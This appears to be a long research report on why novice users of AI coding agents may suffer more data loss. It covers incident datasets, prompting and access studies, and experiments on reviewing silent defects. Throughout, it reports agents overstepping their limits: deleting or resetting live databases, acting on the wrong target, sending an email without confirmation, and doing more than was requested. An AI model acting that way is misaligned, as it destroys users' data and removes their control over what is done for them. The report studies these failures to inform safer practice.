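| ROGUE-AI | A verified incident that qualifies for rebuilding | 199 | None | Only in the rebuilt versions |
| SWE-chat | A coding session | Almost 18,000 | How the user behaved | Yes |

SWE-chat classifies sessions by the user's behavior, so its most common label, "expert nitpicker", is easy to misread as a measure of expertise. It describes a user who keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent. Someone who can't read code could earn the label by repeatedly correcting the color of a button. A better measure of expertise looks feasible, since Anthropic has already rated users' expertise from transcripts and used SWE-chat to illustrate the levels. But SWE-chat also has no field for damage to live systems, so rating its users would supply only one of the two missing measures.

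The way researchers code causes matters as much as the missing field. Al Hasan and Biswas discuss seven contributing factors, all of which describe the agent. The most frequent, with 244 incidents, is that the agent failed to prioritize an instruction. None of the seven would cover a user who didn't know to set a spending alert, as may have happened in the Azure case. ROGUE-AI has a rule with a similar effect. When a report names several causes, the label goes to the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the user's task was unclear. These coding choices make sense for testing agents, but they mean that neither study could have found that users' inexperience contributed, even if it often did.

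Wang and colleagues complain that neither of the two databases they used records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, or who bore the harm. They do not list the user's expertise among the omissions, even though the largest failure mode they identify depends on what the user understood they had delegated.

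Adding a field would help only if the original reports contained the answer. The registry has a field for whether a safeguard held, but the sources don't include that information for 390 of the 487 records. The agent's tool access is unknown for all 487. Even the extensive coverage of Lemkin left his background unclear.

### Why the counts give no rate

The incident collections record failures but not how many times a failure could have happened, so they can't show how risky a task is. More than 65% of the GitHub failures arose in bug fixing and setup. Those tasks may be riskier than others, or people may use agents for them more often.

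In SWE-chat, debugging made up 12.1% of prompts and setting up connections a smaller share, so together they account for less than a quarter. This suggests that bug fixing and setup are overrepresented among failures, but the comparison is rough because the categories don't match well and almost a third of prompts fell under "other". Al Hasan and Biswas write that the risk of catastrophic failure scales directly with the agent's autonomy, but they also write that they cannot estimate how likely failure is for any task, and their data support only the second statement.

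Among registry records in which a generative AI agent acted, the share with real harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. The two groups contain different kinds of records, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of autonomy. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 are demonstrations or vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed, which almost never have a victim. More than half of the records on fully autonomous systems are attacks or accidents, which nearly always have one. Kumar and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about autonomy. They also show how much the figures depend on who publishes, since leaving out a single research website raises the overall share with real harm from 24% to 31%.

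Suppose, for example, that novices run 80,000 sessions with an agent in one month and experts run 20,000, and that both groups lose data once in every 1,000 sessions. Novices then account for 80 of the 100 losses, even though a session with a novice is exactly as risky as a session with an expert.

Now suppose that novices really are twice as risky, so that they have 160 losses while the experts still have 20. If one novice in 20 publishes an account of the loss and every second expert does, a collection will contain 8 novice cases and 10 expert ones. It will appear to show that experts have slightly more accidents, although every record in it is accurate. The number of published cases is the product of three things:

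published cases = sessions × losses per session × share of losses published

Someone who knows only the product can't work out the middle term, and for novices all three are unknown.

Comparisons between novices and experts also depend on whether losses are counted per session or per action. In Anthropic's data, experts' prompts set off more than twice as many actions as novices' prompts. If both groups had the same number of losses and prompts per session, novices would have more than twice as many losses per action. The more useful figure depends on the question. A hosting company planning its support staff would want losses per customer, while someone comparing how well people supervise agents might prefer losses per action on a live system.

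ROGUE-AI can measure how often harm occurs because it runs the sessions itself. It contains 108 offline versions of 96 incidents, nearly all with a matched control that lacks only the hazard identified as the cause in the incident report, such as a test suite that uses the live database. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported kind of harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions, which is good evidence that the hazards cause the harm. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused it in 12% of sessions on a subset of the incidents, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. But these rates are for sessions that already contain a hazard, and nobody knows how often real users' sessions do. If novices leave more hazards in place, their risk would be higher even if agents handled each hazard in the same way for everyone.

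Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the models explained only 2%. These shares depend on how varied the incidents and models were, but they suggest that an agent's record alone would predict losses poorly. The experiment can't show how much the user matters, because the user hardly varies. Each incident has a fixed task, and in some versions a simulated user must confirm actions and approves only those requested in the task. None of those sessions ended in harm, but a novice who can't tell a live database from a test one would judge actions less reliably.

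The wording of the task did matter. The researchers changed one thing at the harmful step in 208 harmful sessions and let the model choose again. In 63 sessions, removing either the request for that step or the pressure in the task cut harm by at least half. The agent in those sessions was partly doing what it was told, and a user who knew about the hazard might have asked for something else.

### Whose failures get recorded

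A failure reaches an incident collection only if somebody notices it, connects it to the agent, writes about it in public and provides enough detail for a researcher to confirm it. Each of these steps is probably harder for a novice.

Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers overrepresent severe and visible failures, so their finding that 60% of the failures they collected were of high or critical severity is weak evidence of how severe a typical failure is. Wang and colleagues add that their sources probably overrepresent consumer products and English-language journalism, and that failures nobody noticed rarely appear. Novices' failures are probably the most likely to be missing for this last reason, since novices can check less of what their apps do.

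The demand for detail favors people who can write a good report. The GitHub study acknowledges that its filtering may have dropped poorly documented failures. The registry set aside 52 leads for which its curators could not retrieve a source, and ROGUE-AI gave priority to incidents with the strongest evidence when choosing which to rebuild. These practices are sound, but they disadvantage someone who writes "it deleted everything, please help" on a forum. A novice can now ask an agent to draft the report, which may reduce this bias but would also make it harder to judge from the writing how much the user knew.

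One entry can also cover many victims. Lovable, an app-building service, generated flawed access checks for more than 170 apps. Wang and colleagues count this as one incident, the same as a single deleted inbox. If novices mostly use the same few services, a fault that affects hundreds of them at once will barely change the totals.

### What a record would need

To find out whether novices are at greater risk, and whether the risk comes from the user, the agent or the two together, a record of each failure would need at least the following:

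- the user's working knowledge of the particular task, which someone should rate from the transcript before the failure, without knowing how the session ended;
- what the user asked for and what they forbade;
- the agent, its model and version, and its settings;
- what the agent could reach, who gave it that access, and whether they knew they had;
- how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether an approval prompt appeared, and how the user answered it;
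- how and when the harm came to light;
- what backups existed, who could restore them, and what came back;
- who bore the loss.

The condition on the first item is meant to prevent circular reasoning. A reviewer who knows that a user lost a database will tend to classify the user as a novice, which then makes novices appear more likely to lose databases.

Researchers also need the same fields for sessions in which nothing went wrong, but they could code a sample rather than millions of them. Epidemiologists studying rare diseases often use a case-control study, which compares people who fell ill with a sample of similar people who did not. Researchers could likewise match each confirmed loss with several uneventful sessions from the same product in the same week. If 60% of the losses involved novices but only 30% of the comparison sessions did, novices would be at greater risk. With enough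 cases, researchers could also check whether the difference in risk between novices and experts is larger with some agents than with others, as one would expect if the risk depends on the combination of user and agent.

Only the companies that run the agents and host the apps have the relevant logs, and even they may not know which sessions ended badly. A session that exposed customer records looks like any other until somebody discovers the exposure. Requests to restore a database would be a practical place to start, since they show that a user has noticed missing data, but they would miss users who don't know they can ask for a restore.

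## How novices instruct agents and what access they give

Experienced operators write requests that include limits they learned from earlier accidents. A novice doesn't know about those limits, so the agent has to guess them, and a wrong guess can do more damage when the agent has more access. Inexperience could cause data loss in this way, but no public record shows whether novices lose data more often than experts.

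### One request in two versions

Suppose the like button has been on the recipe site for a day when members start to see the error "column likes does not exist". The new code uses a column that the live database lacks, because the migration that adds it ran only on the test copy. The owner types "fix the database error".

The agent could do what she asked by adding the missing column, restoring the old version of the code, or resetting the database. A reset deletes everything in the database and rebuilds empty tables from the project's scripts. Programmers often reset test databases because the data there is made up. On the live database, a reset would clear the error but also delete every member's account.

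An experienced operator might write: "Recipe pages on the live site fail because the likes column is missing. Reproduce this on staging and don't connect to production. Write a migration that only adds the column, and a second script that reverses it. Check that the numbers of members and recipes stay the same. Show me both scripts. I'll back up the live database and run the migration myself."

| Decision | "Fix the database error" | The operator's request |
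|---|---|---|
| Which database the agent works on | Any it can reach | Staging only |
| How to clear the error | Add the column, restore the old code or reset the database | Add the column |
| Who changes the live data | The agent | The operator, after reading the script |
| How to undo the change | Undecided | A reverse script and a fresh backup |
| What counts as finished | The error is gone | The error is gone and no records are missing |

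People usually learn to write such requests from accidents. Someone who has run a test command on a live database names the database in later requests. Such experience gives people domain priors, or expectations about what tends to go wrong in a field, how often and how badly. The recipe site's owner doesn't know that a reset exists, so she wouldn't think to forbid one. She could write "be careful with my data", but the agent would still have to work out which commands that rules out.

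Her short request will usually work, since adding the column is the obvious repair and a capable agent will probably choose it. This makes the habit of writing short requests hard to unlearn, because after twenty have gone well, she has no reason to think the next one needs to mention backups.

### What less experienced users leave out

Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, watched 19 students spend an hour each building a budgeting app on Replit. Nine were taking an introductory programming course and ten an advanced software engineering course. The researchers classed a request to fix something as "low context" if it gave the AI little or no new information, as in "it's still not working". Such requests averaged 29% of the introductory students' prompts and 8% of the advanced students'. Seven of the ten advanced students referred to specific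 code or logs in their prompts, but only one of the nine introductory students did.

These students left out context, the facts that help an agent find a fault. The recipe site's owner also left out constraints, which limit how the agent may repair it. An agent can often recover missing context from the code and logs, but a project's files rarely record constraints, such as that the members' table has no backup or that the owner would rather live with a broken button than lose one account. The students' apps held no real customers' data, so the study could not test whether the students would have protected it. Four of the 19 had the agent start the whole project again, which was reasonable for a practice app but could be disastrous for a site with members.

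Practitioners' accounts show that finished products can also lack constraints. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) draws on 518 descriptions of behavior from 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources. Some describe apps without authentication or authorization, the checks on who a user is and what that user may see. Someone who asks for a page that lists a customer's orders may get one that works and never learn that any visitor can open it. Other accounts describe non-developers who built a product and got stuck at the first bug they couldn't diagnose.

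Of the 132 accounts that dealt with checking AI-written code, 36% described skipping it. This is weak evidence of how common skipping is, because the researchers looked for people who used such code with minimal review and excluded experienced developers who checked it critically.

The same researchers then based a survey on the themes of their review. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) compared 54 non-developers with no programming training, 54 beginners who had done tutorials or small projects, and 54 professionals. Non-developers agreed more than the other groups that they let the AI write most or all of the code with little intervention (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 in both other groups). They agreed less that they gave it detailed context such as data, examples or files (3, compared with 4). Professionals agreed more than non-developers that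 they refined the code through dialogue. These differences were modest. Group membership accounted for about 5% to 8% of the variation in answers.

The survey detected no difference on other questions. All three groups had a median of 4 for planning before they prompted and for defining tests or checks in advance. They also held similar views of AI-written code, seeing it as useful for prototypes but often flawed. Non-developers therefore seem to know that the code may be faulty, but this general knowledge does not tell them which fault to rule out. The equal scores for planning and checks are hard to interpret because people rated themselves by their own idea of a check. A non-developer might mean clicking the button, while a professional might mean a test that fails if any member's record changes.

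The type of experience people have seems to matter more than which group they were put in. Once the researchers adjusted for how long people had coded with AI, how many hours a week they did so and how much they coded without it, a person's group no longer predicted how they dealt with errors. People who did more coding without AI were less likely to respond to an error with another prompt and more likely to check the code.

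The survey is more informative about chatbots than about agents. About three quarters of the respondents used ChatGPT, while only 6% of the non-developers used Claude and 2% used Cursor. Probably few of the non-developers had ever given an agent access to a live system, but the survey included no questions about access.

### How experienced users keep requests under control

Casual requests are normal among developers too. *RealSWE* (2026) analyzed 718 opening requests that people wrote to coding agents in the SWE-chat logs. Most were casual, most were commands and most sounded confident. An agent therefore can't tell much about a user from the tone of a request. "Fix the database error" could come from the recipe site's owner or from an operator who has already restricted the agent to a test copy.

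Developers leave out details at the start and add them as they go. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to the assistants in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The developers typically refined the result with one instruction after another. They tended to report symptoms and paste in error messages without diagnosing the fault. Some set explicit limits on what the AI could do.

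Adding instructions after seeing each result works well for the look of a button, which the user can correct in the next message, but a ban on deleting data is useful only if it comes before the deletion. Tang and colleagues excluded command-line agents such as Claude Code from their study. These agents carry out many steps between messages, so users have fewer chances to add a forgotten limit in time.

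The professionals studied by Huang and colleagues kept control by giving the agent little to do at once. The 13 who were observed assigned a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never had the agent carry out more than six at a time. Another described a whole feature in detail, listed the steps and told the agent to do only the first. All 11 who were building something new either wrote the plan themselves or revised and directed the agent's version. Eight said that agents might do more than they were asked, for instance by installing unneeded packages or rewriting whole sections.

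Long prompts were not essential. One developer's longest prompt or plan had 917 words and another's had 43. Professionals also decided which work to keep from the agent. Of the 99 developers who answered the study's survey, eight called agents unsuitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks, and none called them suitable. Huang and colleagues did not compare professionals with novices or measure losses, so their study does not show how much harm these careful practices prevent.

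In Anthropic's session data, experts' prompts set off more actions than novices' prompts did. This doesn't mean that experts assign larger steps, because one small step can require a dozen actions, such as opening files and running tests. An expert who has specified the step well also has less reason to interrupt. Anthropic's data can't confirm that experts give more precise directions, because its classifier used precision as one of the signs of expertise.

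### Error messages as instructions

A novice who pastes in an error message with no comment specifies even less than one who writes "fix the database error". The agent has to infer the goal, which is presumably to make the message disappear, and the novice has set no limits on how to do it.

*RECAP* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recorded 2,034 prompts from students who spent two weeks adding features to a team chat program with GitHub Copilot. Requests to explain an error made up 29% of the prompts. One student spent 11 minutes on an error that came up three times. Each time, Copilot made a superficial repair that produced a new error, which led back to the original one.

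This is a single example from a software engineering course, and a beginner might get stuck for longer. A programmer who notices they are going in circles can stop and read the code, but someone who can't read code has little to send except the next error message. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers reported relying more than professionals did on new prompts instead of debugging. They also agreed more often that they sometimes gave up because they couldn't understand the AI's code. Anthropic found a similar pattern in sessions that ran into trouble. Of those it rated as novice, 19% ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of the others.

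It may be safer for an agent to give up than to keep trying to fix a live database. Each new error message can prompt the agent to try something else, and once the milder repairs have failed, the remaining options may include resetting the database.

### What changed when assistants became agents

Research on novices and AI coding tools began with assistants that suggested code for the user to accept and run. Geng and colleagues, summarizing this work, report that novices often asked for a whole solution at once and lacked the vocabulary and context to describe what they needed. In 2024, Prather and colleagues described a widening gap between students and attributed part of the trouble to metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Students who could not tell that a suggestion was wrong kept following it, which could compound their existing difficulties.

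A student with one of those assistants still decided whether to run the code. Geng and colleagues cite a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which introductory students ran the AI's code only 60% of the time. Not running the code was a poor way to check an assignment, but it also kept the code from deleting anything. A coding agent can run its own code, so a gap in the request can lead directly to an action.

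Agents have also made missing context less of a problem, because they can search a project for the faulty file. This may be one reason the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, although people also used it more for other kinds of work. In 2023, a student who described a problem badly often got code that did not work, while a novice who does so now may get a working app with a database that anyone can read. The gap between novices and experts may therefore have become harder to see.

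### Why the agent ends up with full rights

While working on the recipe site's error, the agent may report that it can't reach the live database and needs the connection string, a line of text with the database's address, a user name and a password. The owner copies one from her hosting company's dashboard and pastes it in. The agent can now do whatever the account it logs in with is allowed to do, and the account that comes with a new database can usually change or delete anything in it.

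An operator would create a second account that can only read data, and have the agent use it to diagnose the fault. The owner probably doesn't know that a database can have more than one account. If she set up a read-only one, the agent's attempt to add the column would fail with a message such as "permission denied". This would look to her like another database error, and the quickest way to clear it would be to paste in the password for the more powerful account.

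Full access also solves a real problem for the site owner, who can't run the migration herself and would be left with a broken site if the agent could only read. The operator can restrict the agent to reading because he or she can run the migration alone. Users who can do less themselves need to give the agent more access to finish the job, and they are also less able to judge how it uses that access.

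Services can make this worse when the easiest option also grants the most access, as Railway conceded about the token that PocketOS used. Asking the agent to choose the access is not reliable either, as the billing request at Anthropic showed. These cases show how novices could end up granting full rights but not how often they do, because none of the prompting studies described above recorded which credentials people handed over.

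The access may also outlast the task. If the agent saves the connection string in a settings file, a session a month later to change fonts could start with the same access to the members' table. The PocketOS agent got its token in much the same way.

### Why a typed prohibition does not bind

The owner could paste in the powerful password and add "do not delete anything". The model uses this instruction, along with the code, the error messages and the rest of the conversation, to work out its next action, so a deletion becomes less likely. But the database doesn't receive this instruction. If the agent sends a command to delete the members' table, the database checks only whether the account has permission.

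A permission limit works even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions. If the agent's account can only read, the database rejects any deletion it attempts. *Why vibe coding fails and how to fix it* (2026), from DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, reports that vibe coding tools treat a user's requirements as preferences, and argues that systems should enforce policies as strict rules.

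An agent can break a typed rule without disregarding it. To obey "don't touch production", it has to recognize production, and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only staging. Obeying "do not delete anything" requires the agent to identify which commands delete things. The command that emptied the software comparison site's database was supposed to compare two versions of the database's structure. A read-only account would have stopped both kinds of mistake, because it blocks commands based on what they would do to the data.

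Permissions have limits too. A restricted account gives little protection if a nearby file contains the password to a more powerful one. Permissions can also be too coarse. If members can delete their own recipes, the site's account needs the right to delete recipes, and the database may be unable to distinguish one member's request from an agent's mistake that deletes every recipe. Typed rules are still useful for such distinctions, and for preferences that no permission can express. Huang and colleagues surveyed 99 developers, 18 of whom used standing rules to guide their agents. A novice may have only the rule, without the restricted account and backup that a professional can add.

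### Limits that users discover too late

People new to agents may discover which limits they wanted only after the agent has crossed them. For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw. This open-source agent runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. The researchers set up the agent's access themselves, with made-up documents and a test email account, so the study can't show what access the students would have granted.

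In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing a preview, and all 20 students identified the missing confirmation as the riskiest part. They rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 out of 5 for this task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, without mentioning a review, but still thought it should have waited for someone to review it.

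Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without authorization even though it did the work well. Less successful results may also partly explain the reaction to the email task, which had the lowest rating for success, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others. But students also objected to actions in tasks that went well. When the agent planned a two-day schedule, eight were surprised that it had saved a file without telling them.

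The researchers thought the most serious task was identifying the right version of a final assignment and checking that nothing was missing. Students did not much want the agent to ask first on this task (2.40), probably because the agent only gave advice and they could check the file before submitting it.

The students wanted a preview of the email because they knew they couldn't take it back once it was sent. Someone who has never run a database wouldn't know to be as careful with "db:push", the command Lemkin's agent ran before he found his data gone.

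## Reviewing work one could not have done

A user who left something out of a request can still catch the mistake when the agent hands back its work, but this means judging work the user could not have produced alone.

Suppose the owner of the recipe site starts selling a cookbook and asks the agent for a page that shows how much each customer has paid. The agent builds the page, but its code doesn't subtract refunds. The page loads, the agent's tests pass, and the owner's trial order shows the right total. This is a silent defect, an error that passes the checks the user can see. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) planted the same mistake in an experiment with programmers, and three of the twelve who received it submitted the code without fixing it.

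The owner could miss the refund error for four reasons. She may not expect an error in refunds. She may expect one but not know which test would reveal it. She may run the right test and misread the result. Or she may think a wrong total on one page does little harm, even though her accountant uses that page to work out her tax. Fixing one of these problems may not help if the others remain, since a warning about refunds is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to test them.

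### Not expecting the error

People who have run a shop know that refunds and cancelled orders cause trouble, so they check those first. The owner, like the non-developers Fawzy and colleagues surveyed, may know only that AI-written code is often faulty.

Security flaws are common in apps like hers. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports that 91.0% of the publicly deployed vibe-coded apps it covers had at least one vulnerability. About two thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities were critical or high severity. Some arose because nobody involved had recognized that the app needed a particular protection, and a user who has never heard of that protection won't know to ask for it.

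Novices may also not expect errors in features that used to work. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) had three coding systems build four small web apps through a series of requests. In an app for scheduling workshop speakers, an early rule limited each speaker to one slot. A later request allowed several speakers in the same slot, and all three systems then dropped the early rule. Programmers expect changes to break old features, so they rerun old tests. A novice would probably try out only the new feature.

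Even people who know about a risk may not think of it at the right moment. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched them code with an AI assistant. None of those who took part in the coding sessions put a security requirement in their first prompt, though some had just described the relevant dangers in the interview.

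### Not knowing which test would reveal it

The owner could place ten more orders for the cookbook and get the correct total each time, because the code handles purchases properly. A cancelled order would also look right. To expose the error, she would have to buy a book, refund it in full and check that the total returns to zero. A useful test gives different results for right and wrong code, and to find one she needs some idea of how the code might be wrong.

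Some of the failures that Vir and colleagues found are easy to miss in an ordinary trial. In one image gallery, the code saved a user's favorites by their position on the page, so after a reload they could refer to different pictures. Someone who marked three favorites and saw three marks had no obvious reason to reload. In a shopping app that the researchers use as an illustration, entering a valid discount code produces the message "Discount applied!", but the app neither shows nor saves the lower total.

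Asking for more automatic tests doesn't necessarily help. Every test needs a correct answer to compare with, and programmers call the difficulty of supplying one the "oracle problem". Vir and colleagues point out that test generators often take the expected answer from the existing code. A test generated this way for the cookbook page would treat the wrong total as correct and pass every time. Somebody has to specify, independently of the code, that a refunded customer has paid nothing. The owner knows this, but she may not realize that she has to supply it for the test.

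### Misreading the evidence

Suppose she does refund an order and the page still shows $30. She might assume that refunds take a few days to appear, and move on, even though the proof of the defect is on her screen.

Programmers also misread evidence, even when someone has picked it out for them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. Participants judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, about the same as chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

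The most lopsided example was a function that listed the items two lists had in common. About 92% of the people who saw the correct assertion recognized it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it would reject some valid answers when an item appeared twice in a list.

These figures imply that a programmer's approval is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If 20% of assertions are wrong, and programmers approve 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the wrong ones, about 15% of approved assertions are wrong.

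Plain-language explanations, which novices depend on, did not improve accuracy overall. Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked made people less accurate than exact comments did. They also made people more confident than they were with no comment. An agent's positive summary of its own changes could have the same effect on someone who can't read the code, though Kaufman and colleagues did not test this.

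### Misjudging the stakes

People check more when they think an error would matter. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular users of AI, who said they looked less closely when the stakes were low or they were in a hurry. One participant in the experiment said they had put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes".

This is a sensible way to decide what to check closely if the user can tell which tasks are dangerous. But the harm a defect can do depends on what else uses the result, and a novice often can't see that. The owner thinks of the cookbook page as something she glances at on Sundays. If the agent later uses the same totals to decide who gets a loyalty discount, the refund error will start costing her money even though the page looks the same.

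### What a review is worth

A rough calculation shows how the deficits combine. Suppose that 20% of an agent's outputs are defective, that 60% of the defective ones pass the visible checks, and that correct outputs always pass. Of 1,000 outputs, 800 are correct and pass, and 120 of the 200 defective ones pass as well. The chance that an output which passes is nevertheless defective is therefore

120 / (800 + 120) = 13%

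A pass lowers the risk only from 20% to 13%. A novice who assumes that 2% of outputs are defective would, by the same reasoning, expect 12 defective outputs among the 992 that pass and put the risk at 1.2%. Her reasoning is sound, but her starting assumption makes the estimate about eleven times too low.

Let a review cost $50 of the user's time and a missed defect cost $1,000. The loss that a review can be expected to prevent is

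chance of a defect × detection rate × cost of a missed defect

The detection rates in the table are rounded from the results of Dissanayake and colleagues for advanced, intermediate and beginner programmers.

| Reviewer | Chance of a defect after a pass | Detection rate | Loss prevented | After the $50 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced, right starting assumption | 13% | 57% | $74 | $24 gain |
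| Intermediate, right starting assumption | 13% | 39% | $51 | $1 gain |
| Beginner, right starting assumption | 13% | 17% | $22 | $28 loss |
| Advanced, assumes 2% are defective | 1.2% | 57% | $7 | $43 loss |
| Beginner, assumes 2% are defective | 1.2% | 17% | $2 | $48 loss |

The two rows with the 2% assumption show what the reviewer would expect a review to deliver, which is less than it really would. An advanced programmer who made that assumption would skip a worthwhile review.

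Even after the beginner corrects her assumption and knows that about one passing output in eight is defective, she would find so few of the defects that a review still costs more than it saves. On these figures, a review saves more than it costs only if the detection rate is above 38%. A beginner who doesn't read the agent's work may therefore be making a reasonable decision, and advice to "always review the code" would cost her money.

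At a 17% detection rate, a review becomes worthwhile once a missed defect would cost more than about $2,300. Losing a members' database could easily cost that much. But if the owner believes a defect would cost her $100, even an expert's review seems to her to provide $7 of benefit for $50 of work.

Better tests can reduce the risk of a defect more than a closer reading of the output can. If the checks let only 10% of defective outputs through, an output that passed would have a 2.4% chance of being defective, and at these prices even the advanced programmer could skip the review.

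The 20% and 60% are invented, and real rates vary widely with the task. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents 186 feature requests from real projects in which a human programmer had once written vulnerable code. The best agent's code worked in 57% of the tasks, but 79.3% of those working solutions had security flaws. The agent used a 2025 model, and the researchers deliberately chose dangerous tasks, so this is not the rate for ordinary work today. But it shows that the risk after a successful test can be far higher than 13%. With a 79% chance of a defect, even a review that catches 17% of defects would prevent $135 of loss on average. Someone who knows which jobs carry such a high risk can focus their reviews on those, while a novice has to review every job equally or guess. The novice would also probably catch fewer than 17% of security flaws.

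### Thirty-six programmers and their silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues tested review directly. Their 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and each used an agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail and a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect. Participants had to get the checks to pass before submitting their work, but the instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

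Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. By self-rated skill, the 6 beginners resolved 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the 7 advanced programmers 57.1%. At two silent defects per participant, that is 2 of 12 for beginners and 8 of 14 for advanced programmers. The upward trend across the three groups was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = .041). The beginners' result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%, so the calculation above is a weak forecast for any particular beginner.

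People who often handed multi-step tasks to AI agents did not catch detectably more defects than people who rarely did. A founder who has launched several apps with an agent may therefore be no better at finding a silent defect than someone who started last week.

Participants were also poor judges of their own success. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether they caught a defect or missed it, so asking them if they were sure would have revealed very little.

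Time spent was more informative. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though they presumably spent part of the extra time on the repair. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking as more thorough on the one they caught, by 0.93 points out of 5. So people had some sense of when they were checking more carefully than usual, but couldn't tell whether they had checked enough.

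The researchers also traced where each review went wrong. In 6 of the 43 misses, the participant relied on the supplied checks alone. In 23, they added only a generic check, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 5, they tested a reasonable concern unrelated to the defect. In another 5, they produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't recognize what it meant. In the last 4, they saw the problem but failed to fix it.

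Most misses thus happened before the participant had any useful evidence to read. A participant who expected no error and one who expected an error but couldn't think of a better test could both run a generic check, and they would look the same in the logs. Both need a more specific idea of what might be wrong. More checks of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because rerunning a supplied example gives the same answer.

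The individual defects differed greatly in difficulty.

| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Test that reveals it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merges classes that only touch | One class starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves people out of their second class | One person attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | Readings arrive out of order | 4 of 12 |
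| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request appears later in the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag in capitals and lower case | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Participants did best on refunds, which are familiar to anyone who shops online. They did worst on the exact boundary between two time slots, where programmers learn to suspect errors because they have made them before. With a dozen people per task, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people look for the errors they already know. It also means that the owner of the recipe site might be better at reviewing her cookbook page than most of what the agent builds for her.

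### After a visible failure

Seeing one error can lead people to expect more. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success seems to have been enough to make them less wary again.

The group with the intervening success had only six people, however, and task order affected which defects they faced. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But when they pooled all the sequences, participants caught 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one, so any effect was too brief to show in the totals. The pattern resembles automation complacency, in which people check a system less when it has usually worked.

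Learning that their own finished work was wrong may have helped participants more. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had fared. Participants then resolved 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They had already gone beyond the supplied checks over 90% of the time and were no more likely to do so now, but they recognized the defect more often. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The finding is also hard to apply to novices, because nobody tells the owner of a recipe site which silent defects she has accepted.

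All the participants could read at least simple Python, and they knew exactly what each function was supposed to do. The owner has neither advantage, so the beginners' 17% may be too high for her. But she cares more about her site than the participants did about a fictional gym's waiting list, so she might look for longer.

### A complete analysis with nothing behind it

Reviewing work outside one's own field is hard for experienced professionals too. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes with a coding agent to complete a data-science task the company had used in hiring. Based on participants' ratings of their own data-science experience, 8 were experts and 12 were novices. Many of the novices were senior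 in other jobs.

The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left. They therefore had to create a proxy for leaving and be frank about its limits.

When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, it built the stand-in from the same measurements it then used to make predictions. It might, for example, class everyone who sends few emails as likely to leave, and then "predict" who will leave from the number of emails they send. Such a model scores above 90% accuracy because it has recovered the rule that defined the stand-in, so the score doesn't show whether it can predict who will really leave. Data scientists call this error label leakage. The high score makes the error worse because a novice will take it as proof that the model works.

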